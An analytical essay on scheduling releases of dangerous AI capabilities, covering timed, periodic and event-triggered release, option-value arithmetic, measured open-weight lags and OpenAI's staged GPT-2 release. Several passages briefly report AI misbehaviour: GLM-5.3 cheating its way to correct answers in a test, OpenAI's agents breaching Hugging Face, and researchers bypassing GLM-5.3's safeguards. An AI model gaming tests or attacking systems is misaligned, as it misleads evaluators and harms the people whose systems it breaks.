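# Release schedules for dangerous machine-learning capabilities: fixed dates, periodic reassessment and event triggers

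## Release schedules and where the options come from

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide when to give others access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find serious flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. The software's maintainers could use the model to repair it, but criminals and hostile states could use it to break in. Anthropic's first decision, on 7 April, was *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme in which selected organisations use the model to secure critical software. About 50 companies and organisations received access, according to KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026). Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public, but its stated goal was for customers to eventually use models of the same class safely and at scale.

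That goal left open when the next group would get access. Some weeks into the programme, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and that verifying, disclosing and patching them was now the slow part of the work. Any attacker with an equally capable model could exploit the flaws that remain unpatched. Meanwhile, maintainers outside the programme have to work without the tool.

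A release schedule sets out the stages of a release and the rule for moving from one stage to the next. Each stage specifies what the developer releases, to whom and in what form. Form matters most when the developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. The alternative is hosted access, in which the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can monitor, limit or end its use. Vetted access is hosted access for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Project Glasswing began in this form, and on 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened three tiers of vetted access to security professionals who qualify.

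### The menu of 2019

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, set out release options into which these choices still fit. They wrote mainly about synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images and text that a machine-learning system generates or alters, but thought that many of the same considerations applied to machine-learning research in general. Their running example was voice cloning, which translators and audio editors can use, but so can telephone fraudsters. They thought that framing the decision as a choice between releasing and not releasing polarised the debate, so they split it into what a developer releases, when, and to whom.

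The first list covers what to release, from a finished program through source code, training data and trained models to a paper or just the idea of a harmful use. A finished tool is enough for someone with little skill or a weak motive, while code and trained models help people who already have some technical ability. An idea helps an attacker who had not realised that the technique was useful, so a developer who announces a dangerous capability but withholds the model has still released the idea. The list of recipients runs from the general public to people whose requests are approved case by case, people with a standing clearance for a given safety level, and informal circles of research groups that trust one another.

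There are five options for timing. Periodic evaluation is now commonly called periodic reassessment, and "evented release" is called event-triggered release. The last column of the table gives each option's default, meaning what happens if nobody decides. Ovadya and Whittlestone do not list defaults, but each one follows from how the option works.

| Option | What moves the release forward | Default |
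|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Nothing further; everything goes out at once | Release |
| Timed release | A date set in advance, which leaves time to prepare for possible harms | Release on the date |
| Periodic reassessment | A review at set intervals, for example every two months, of whether progress on mitigation now allows release | The capability stays withheld |
| Event-triggered release | A type of outside event, for example someone else replicating or publicising the same technology | The capability stays withheld until the event |
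| Staged release | A fixed timeline or outside events, at each of which a more powerful version goes out | Depends on the rule that governs the stages |

Some of these ideas have precedents in other fields. Ovadya and Whittlestone note that timed release is common in information security, where people who find a flaw often withhold the details until the vendor has had a chance to fix it. Repeated review has a precedent in institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects and can later suspend or end a study they approved. Ovadya and Whittlestone also caution that the existence of a norm in another field does not prove that people there follow it widely, or that it does more good than harm.

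Periodic reassessment and event-triggered release both assume that the risk of a release can fall while the developer waits. It can fall because defences improve, or because other people acquire the capability anyway. The second lowers the marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a model that merely repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds very little risk. The usual outside trigger for release is independent replication, in which another party builds the same capability without the developer's weights or code. Replication ends the developer's lead time, the period between the developer having a capability and others having an equivalent. But if the other party keeps its version private, the general public still lacks the capability,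 and a public release would add most of the risk that it would have added before.

Developers now also use readiness conditions, which the 2019 menu does not list separately. A readiness condition is a stated standard, such as a working safeguard or a patched flaw, that the developer must meet before the next stage. Anthropic made wider release of models like Mythos Preview depend on safeguards against misuse that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. That pause has no fixed end date and lasts until the classifiers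 are good enough. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the six-week delay in Johnson's headline is a separate, calendar-based measure that applies to the early training of Anthropic's next model.

A developer can combine staged release with the other four options, because those options determine when to take each step of the release. It might publish a small version of a model now and a larger one on a fixed date, or start with vetted partners and review every two months whether to admit the public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) defines staged release as taking place over a predetermined amount of time. The 2019 list of options is less strict, since it allows outside events to prompt the next stage.

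The steps can also vary. Ovadya and Whittlestone had in mind releasing increasingly powerful versions, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* connects that precedent with Anthropic's decision. Staged release now also covers releasing one model to increasingly wide groups. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes both this widening and a sequence in which hosted access comes first and the weights follow, provided the developer is confident that systemic risk is minimal. The Chinese company Z.AI followed such a sequence with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI broadened hosted access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, whose co-authors include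 Z.AI staff, and it does not show that the order of the steps prevented any harm.

### The access ratchet

The order matters because most steps cannot be reversed. Ovadya and Whittlestone trace a path from a laboratory capability to large-scale harm. Malicious actors first have to know about the capability and believe it can help them. They then need the skills and resources to make it work, and they will keep using it only if it seems worthwhile. Synthetic faces had moved well along this path by 2019. For over a year, generating fairly good ones had required technical expertise, but then websites began to produce them for anyone, ready for use on fake accounts. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without becoming an easy-to-use product, and its creators had chosen not to share their code.

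Society has a much harder time dealing with a technology once it is easy to use and misusing it has proved profitable. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, because people can rarely undo an increase in access. A developer who has waited too long can still release the model, although the benefits lost in the meantime are not recovered, while one who has released too early usually cannot take it back. The ratchet also weakens the common argument that a capability is safe to release because nobody has yet misused it, since that capability may be many steps away from a working criminal tool or only one.

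How far a developer can reverse a release depends on its form. A host can monitor use, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists broader access, easier customisation and local use as distinctive properties of downloadable weights, along with the inability to rescind access or monitor use. These attractions and the loss of control both arise because the copy is on someone else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an example of a release that its developer could not reverse, since people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month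 from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

Platforms such as Hugging Face can partly undo a release of weights by removing the model from their sites, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But existing copies remain, and the developer cannot make their owners install a fix, whereas a host can correct a model for all its users at once. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. This is the main reason for scheduling hosted access before the release of weights.

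Hosted access is only partly reversible. A developer can cut off a user, but any exploit the user has already written with the model's help still works, and fraud victims do not get their money back. The developer also has to keep the weights from leaking while the model is hosted. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and intended to release the weights afterwards. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage, and the company lost control of the release schedule.

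### Four difficulties

Ovadya and Whittlestone name four difficulties in reducing harm by limiting access to research. They do not relate these difficulties to rules for timing a release, but each one is a bigger problem for some rules than for others.

The composition problem is that two independent pieces of research that each seem harmless can together enable serious misuse. Periodic reassessment can miss such combinations, because reviewers who examine one capability at a time may approve both. To catch the combination, they would have to consider everything else that is available or soon will be. If one model's weights are already public, the next review comes too late, since anyone can combine that model with others without telling the developer. Ovadya and Whittlestone suspect that transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model trained for one task to another, makes this problem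 especially hard.

Research often advances gradually, which makes it difficult to draw a line between what is dangerous and what is not. A staged release can reproduce this "slow drip" problem on a smaller scale. If each version is only slightly more capable than the last, every step may look acceptable while the total risk becomes large. Tse and colleagues warn of the same effect across successive open-weight releases and recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend has shifted the appropriate threshold for release. Gradual progress also makes event triggers harder to apply, because when rivals close the gap a little at a time, nobody can easily say when they reached "the same" capability.

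The conflation problem arises when the same ability is both useful and harmful. A system that writes convincing dialogue, for example, can support people or manipulate them at scale. Anthropic has met this problem in computer security, where helpful and destructive uses are so mixed that it is hard to build safeguards that are both strong and precise. A timed release does not separate the two uses, so its benefit is limited to whatever defences people build before the release date. A developer who instead holds the release until a precise safeguard exists may wait indefinitely.

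The defector problem arises when some researchers or organisations agree to hold back and others ignore the agreement and gain a competitive edge. Event-triggered release is the most exposed to this problem, because if the trigger is someone else releasing an equivalent, the least cautious party sets the date for everyone who adopted the rule. A developer with a fixed date or a regular review keeps control of its own release, but its restraint does less for safety once a rival has released an equivalent.

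Ovadya and Whittlestone list options without recommending a schedule, and they report no test of one. Their two-month interval is an illustration, and they give no evidence that it is better than one month or six. They report that some people consider restriction futile where incentives are strong or barriers low, because it cannot prevent misuse in the long run. Others reply that slowing the spread still makes a significant difference, especially if it gives defenders time to prepare. Ovadya and Whittlestone themselves claim that even with all four difficulties unsolved, release practices could reduce harm substantially if they affect how fast people put a harmful technology to use.

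## What waiting gains, and how long the gain lasts

When a developer holds back a dangerous capability, testers can use the delay to find out how much harm it would do and whether safeguards prevent that harm. Other people can use the delay to repair the software or change the procedures that an attacker would exploit. The developer can act on the test results only while it still controls the release, but repaired software stays repaired even if somebody else releases the capability first.

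Delay also has drawbacks, most obviously that people go without the capability's benefits. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued when it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 that developers of open-source software and smaller security teams should have advanced tools for cyber defence, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai had a product to promote, but defenders do use such models. Hugging Face used the earlier GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delay also hinders safety research that needs the weights themselves. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says this includes some of its own work.

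The developer loses revenue too. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended its model Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government blocked foreign access to it, and this gave Chinese rivals an opening, according to South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026). This was a government restriction, but a planned delay can also leave customers needing another supplier. When revenue moves to a competitor, the developer loses but society doesn't necessarily, while most of the harm from a bad release falls on other people. A company that considers only its own finances will therefore release earlier than the public would want.

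### Why an irreversible choice favours waiting

Economists worked out how to value this kind of delay in the 1970s, for decisions about wild land. A planner deciding whether to build in a wild valley does not yet know how much future generations will value it in its natural state. The planner can preserve it now and build later, but cannot restore it after building. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year showed that keeping both options open has an extra value that a comparison of average outcomes leaves out. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more, but not a dislike of risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value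 in Environmental Economics*, discusses how it relates to a similar idea in the theory of business investment.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a capability is useful for two periods and yields benefits worth 10 in each period that it is public. There is a 0.2 probability that it also causes a one-time harm of 80 after it becomes public. One period of testing reveals whether it would cause this harm. The numbers include benefits and harms to everybody, not just to the developer.

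Releasing now brings 20 in benefits and 16 in expected harm (0.2 × 80), for a net value of 4. Never releasing is worth 0, so releasing now is the better of these two options. A developer can also wait one period, giving up the first 10 in benefits, to learn whether the capability is harmful, and then release it in period two only if it is harmless. That plan is worth 8 (0.8 × 10), twice as much as releasing now.

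The quasi-option value here is also 8. Waiting is worth 8 with the test result and 0 without it, because a developer who had waited and had no result would do best to keep withholding. Releasing in period two without the result would be worth 10 − 16 = −6. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In this example, the test adds only 4 to the value of the whole decision, because a developer who could not run it would release at once and get 4.

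The value of waiting depends heavily on how good the test is. Suppose the test detects a harmful capability with probability *q* and never raises a false alarm. Each harmful capability it misses does 70 of net harm in period two (80 of harm less 10 of benefit), so waiting is worth 8 − 14(1 − *q*). This exceeds 4, the value of releasing at once, only if *q* is above about 0.71. On these numbers, a developer whose tests miss a third of dangerous capabilities would do better to release at once than to wait and rely on the tests.

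Waiting also does not reveal some information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that people learn as time passes, whether or not anyone builds on the land. A laboratory can learn privately whether its model writes working exploits, but much less easily how criminals would organise themselves around the model or how quickly banks would respond. If a period of waiting revealed nothing, it would be worth 0 in the example, and immediate release would be the better choice.

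The advantage of waiting also depends on the two-period horizon. If the capability stayed useful for four periods, releasing now and waiting would both be worth 24, and over five periods releasing now would be worth more, because the harm in this example happens once while the benefits continue to accumulate. If a developer expects the harm to recur, as it would with fraud, a longer horizon is not a reason to release now.

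### When somebody else may release first

So far the developer has had sole control of the capability. Suppose instead that others release it at the start of period two with probability *r*, whatever the developer has learned by then. If they do, the public gets 10 in benefits and 16 in expected harm, a net of −6. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *r*) − 6*r*, or 8 − 14*r*, which beats releasing now only when *r* is below 4/14, or about 0.29. If the other release is certain, waiting deprives the public of a period of benefits and prevents none of the harm.

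The figure of 0.29 is based on the assumption that someone else's release causes the same harm as the developer's own would have. There is reason to expect less, because defenders have had time to prepare and the other model may be weaker or available only through hosted access. If the possible harm from the other release is 60 instead of 80, waiting is better up to *r* = 0.4. If it is 40, the threshold rises to *r* = 0.67, and if it is below 30, waiting is better even when the other release is certain.

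The harm could also be greater, because the other party may take less care. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around the safeguards on Z.ai's model, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so an outside test would carry more weight.

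A rival's carelessness is an argument for releasing first only if an early release would keep the rival from releasing. Suppose the rival's version could cause harm of 120 and comes out with probability *r* whether the first developer releases now or waits. Releasing now is then worth 4 − 8*r* and waiting is worth 8 − 22*r*, so the threshold stays at 0.29, because the extra harm counts against both choices equally. If an early release would stop the rival, the threshold drops to 0.18.

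### Measured lags

Nobody can directly observe how long others will need to build a capability its developer has kept private. As a proxy, researchers measure how long the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, take to match earlier closed models.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
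| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests | Cyber tasks, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated network attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months |

The general figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and measured its lag from the most recent date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.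 This test favours the open-weight model, and when Epoch required a higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

AISI ran its own tests, giving each model 70 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the strongest models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. AISI also ran models ten times each on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also lack active defenders, and a model may stall because it is bad at long plans rather than at hacking.

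The latest of these figures, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of cyber capability. Comparing only the ability to build sophisticated, end-to-end exploits without help gives a shorter lag. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April as the first model that could do this. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two more weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as having strong capabilities of the same kind, which puts the lag on that ability at under five months.

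These figures do not show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. The gap AISI measured narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch's general figure rose by a month, and the tests differ too much to form one series.

### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

All of these lags measure the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched, but a developer deciding whether to wait needs to know how long its newest model will stay unmatched. For example, the analyst yaroslavvb (2026) reports in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but that the best closed model by then had scored 60. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable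 than the strongest closed US models. If a developer has just made an unusually large advance, the lag on its previous models may be a poor guide to how long the new one will stay unmatched. AISI similarly warns that its own results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Public benchmarks can also make open-weight models look less far behind than they are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting can lower the scores and make the gap look larger. Some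 high scores do not reflect the skill that the test is meant to measure. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model reached some correct answers by cheating when the security company Irregular tested it.

The measured lag can also depend on the software around a model. The newsletter Interconnects objects that Epoch and CAISI run coding tasks in a very simple set-up, without the tools that companies train their models to use. In November 2026, the Israeli firm A Security tested seven models in its own four-agent hacking system, on web applications it had built for the test so that no model could have trained on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, as did the best of the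 five closed models. On that task, DeepSeek and GLM did not lag behind the closed models tested, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test did not include Anthropic's models.

Lead time starts when a developer first has a capability, which may be months before any public score exists. Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and developers do not always release their best models. Rivals can also study a public model's answers and train on them, which they cannot do with a private model. For both reasons, a withheld capability could stay unmatched for longer than the measured lags.

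A developer's lead over other closed developers can be far shorter. Epoch dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through hosted access, so its release did not have the same consequences as publishing weights. Anyone who quotes a lead time needs to specify whether it is over a competitor with a guarded model or a member of the public with a copy.

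### From a lag to a chance

A mean lag does not give *r*, the chance that somebody releases an equivalent before the wait is over. The simplest way to get from one to the other is to assume that replication is equally likely in every month that it has not yet happened. If the mean lag is *m* months, the chance that nobody has released an equivalent after *t* months is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*)

and *r* is 1 − *S*(*t*). With a mean lag of four months, the capability stays exclusive for three months with probability 0.47 and for six months with probability 0.22. The next table applies the formula to the measured lags, using midpoints where the source gives a range. The last column shows how long a developer could wait before *r* passes 0.29, if the payoffs in the example stay the same whatever the length of a period.

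| Mean lag | Still exclusive after 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | Longest wait that beats releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Epoch, general) | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 1.3 months |
| 5.5 months (AISI, 2026) | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1.9 months |
| 6.5 months (Epoch, cyber) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2.2 months |
| 8 months (AISI, 2025) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 2.7 months |

So on these payoffs waiting pays for weeks, perhaps two months, unless the delay also reduces the harm that somebody else's release would do.

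The assumption of a constant rate is convenient but not very realistic. It implies that a rival is as likely to succeed in the first week as in the twentieth, although training and testing a model takes months. If every replication took exactly four months, a three-month wait would be perfectly safe and a six-month wait would always fail. Real lags probably lie between these extremes, so the formula overstates the risk early on and understates it later. Epoch and AISI track whichever open-weight model is best at the time, so their figures already describe the first rival to arrive. A developer therefore should not shorten the lag again to account for several rivals.

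### Using the interval to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner proposed treating the interval between the best models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare for it. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly once someone has reached it. A government can track the most advanced systems by watching a few huge computing clusters. But to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, it has to watch more and more people with ever cheaper equipment, so its controls become more intrusive and less effective.

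Later measurements fit the cost part of this argument. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the first and an estimated $0.28 for the second, which came out five months later. Permanent restriction would also be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* says that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that it was somewhat enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. Published model weights don't depend on any equivalent material.

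Toner suggests several uses for the interval besides using good models against bad ones. Operators of power grids and water systems could learn what attacks to expect and get help changing their practices. Security companies could build the newest capabilities into their products before attackers have them. For biological threats, she mentions screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers the measures as a sketch. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had earlier made the general case for adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. They argue that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad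 ones.

That definition corresponds to the harm figure in the example, so we can calculate how much defenders would have to adapt to justify a delay. With a mean lag of four months, a three-month wait gives *r* = 0.53. Waiting is then better than releasing now only if defenders use that time to cut the possible harm by more than 40%, from 80 to below 48. A six-month wait requires a reduction of 55%. If defenders cannot manage this, waiting mostly postpones the benefits.

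Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide availability of a capability, and she considers the usual lag before open equivalents appear valuable for this. They can also recognise the capability sooner, through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous tasks, so that preparation starts earlier. The second method doesn't reduce public access. But when she wrote, Toner had in mind a lag of "months or years", and the measured cyber lags are at the short end of that range. She concedes that the buffer might be too short or the work too hard, and that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

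A more basic objection is that defenders may not use the time. Project Glasswing's partners did use it, although patching fell behind. Much of the equipment at risk is outside such programmes. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* points to networked cameras, door-access panels and building ventilation systems, which rarely receive patches and whose owners often do not know which devices they have. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, says that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change tactics in a week. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after April. If that is right, defenders are limited by how fast they can install patches, and a longer search for flaws does little to help.

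Fixing a flaw can even help attackers for a while. Open-source projects publish the corrected code, which reveals where the flaw was, before most users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed a single click from the victim. Time spent finding and fixing flaws in such software protects users only once they have installed the update.

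## Dividing a release into stages

Private testing shows a developer little about how the public would use a model. A staged release lets the developer watch how people use an early version and use that evidence to decide about the next stage. The evidence is more useful when the early stage closely resembles the later one, and how closely they match depends on how the developer divides the release.

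### What each kind of stage can reveal

A developer can divide a release by size, training several versions of a model with different numbers of parameters and publishing the smallest first. The developer can then see what people want such a model for, and researchers can practise detecting its output. If an ability grows smoothly with size, the developer can also measure it in two or three versions and estimate how much the next one will add. But *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, language models do no better than random guessing until developers train them with large amounts of computing power. If finding software flaws were such an ability, a small model would lack it, and a year of harmless use of the small model would be no evidence about the large one.

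A developer can instead release the full-size model with some abilities removed or blocked, for example by a filter that rejects certain requests. The developer may also hold back a function such as fine-tuning, which lets users train the finished model further on new data. According to Solaiman, users could only send queries to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, when OpenAI first offered it. Solaiman notes that a host can add fine-tuning later.

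This kind of stage mainly tests the block. The developer can count how often users get around it and how often it obstructs harmless requests. An image filter, for example, may fail to tell sexual content from nonsexual nudity. But as long as the block holds, the developer doesn't learn what people would do with the blocked ability, which it needs to know before lifting the block. If the block fails, the developer finds out, but some of the harm it wanted to prevent also occurs. If the developer instead removes the ability from the model, users have nothing to get around, so the developer learns even less about the next stage.

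Developers can also release the same model to more people, or to different kinds of people. Expanding from a thousand vetted users to ten thousand mainly reveals faults too rare to appear in the smaller group, whereas opening the model to the public changes who uses it. Vetted professionals are good at finding technical faults and can say whether the model helps with real work. They don't behave like attackers, because they have different goals and the developer knows who they are. A vetted group would therefore be expected not to misuse even a very dangerous model. The vetted programmes through which developers began releasing cyber models in 2026 have this weakness, which developers can partly offset by paying testers to attack the model.

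The vetted group may also be larger than the developer thinks. Solaiman points out that users can share their screens or login details and, if the developer gave them the weights, can send those to others. The developer is then wrong about which population it is learning about from that stage.

Offering hosted access before releasing the weights is the best way for a developer to see what people ask for. The developer learns much less about what people could do with their own copy, because safety controls are easier to weaken or disable on a downloaded model. It can learn some of this by attacking its own weights before publishing them, or by letting outside researchers fine-tune them for harmful purposes under supervision.

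Solaiman writes that no standard period exists for these stages, and that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months and sometimes years. If the measured lead times of four to seven months still hold, a developer has time for only a few stages of that length.

### The GPT-2 release

OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, is the standard example of staging by size. OpenAI published four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest.

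| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of text from larger versions, and a first tool for detecting such text |
| August | 774 million | A technical report and a legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, and a more accurate detection model |

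According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI decided in February 2019 to withhold the full model because it was so good at generating fake news, and published a version 8% of its size. The company adopted this schedule in May, when it replaced that decision with what it called a staged release, which would lead up to the full model.

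OpenAI wrote in its technical report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models got larger. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI added that larger models tend to write coherent text more reliably, so it was more worried about their misuse and wanted to use findings from the smaller models to decide what to do with the larger ones. This approach assumes that the small models are similar enough to the large ones for the findings to apply to both.

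The dataset that came with the May release partly removed the need for that assumption. Researchers who wanted to recognise text from the large versions could study examples without having the models that produced them. OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face had taken a similar approach to holding models back, as had a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a comparable text generator called Grover.

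By August, OpenAI had four research partners. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use GPT-2, the University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. The partners analysed both the 774-million-parameter version and the full-size model, so a vetted group had the final stage while the public was still receiving smaller versions.

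The partners' early results gave cause for concern. In one group of readers in the Cornell study, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the 72% does not apply to unselected output. The accuracy of detection software was in the low to mid-90% range, and fine-tuning the model lowered it. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

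OpenAI said that the research on credibility made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but it still published the 774-million version. According to MIT Technology Review, it did so because monitoring had found no attempts at malicious use, while people had built several useful tools with the earlier versions, including ones for completing code, correcting grammar and answering medical questions. More than five groups had also told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had yet published a version of the largest size. OpenAI now planned to release its own largest version in a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version changed its mind.

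### The replication at Brown

Within days, Gokaslan and Cohen, two recent master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues published a model of the same size as the one OpenAI was withholding. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay worked only if GPT-2 was hard to replicate and required specialised knowledge. Neither student had experience in language modelling. The group estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided, and thought that slower methods would cost considerably less.

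They did this mostly by reusing other people's work. OpenAI had described its training data only briefly, so they rebuilt something like it by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the training program, they adapted the code of Grover, whose developers were withholding its largest versions. Public code from one cautious project thus helped to reproduce a model that another had held back, which is an instance of the composition problem that Ovadya and Whittlestone describe. The Brown model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried.

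Gokaslan and colleagues gave two reasons for publishing their weights. So many others could do the same that keeping their copy private would protect nobody. The release would also help defenders, because large language models were then the most effective way to recognise text written by such models. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding a model slows research into countermeasures more than it slows replication.

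OpenAI's later results support part of Cohen's argument. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to recognise, but that training on such text made a detector more accurate and more robust. A defender who has only the small model therefore builds a worse detector. But a detector can be trained on a large model's output without access to the model's weights, and OpenAI had offered such output in May.

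### November and the case for the last stage

OpenAI published the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, with its code and weights, in November. Larger language models had come out since August, and the Brown model was already public. OpenAI said it had still kept to its original plan to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. This reason was unrelated to the risk of GPT-2 itself. By then, publishing the model carried little marginal risk, and another month's delay could have improved safety only slightly.

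Cornell researchers had meanwhile asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a scale of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to release the full version. But the total rise from the version that was public in May was 0.84, and most of it had come with the August release. Looking only at the last step misses this earlier increase, which is the slow-drip problem again, although the total rise here was not large.

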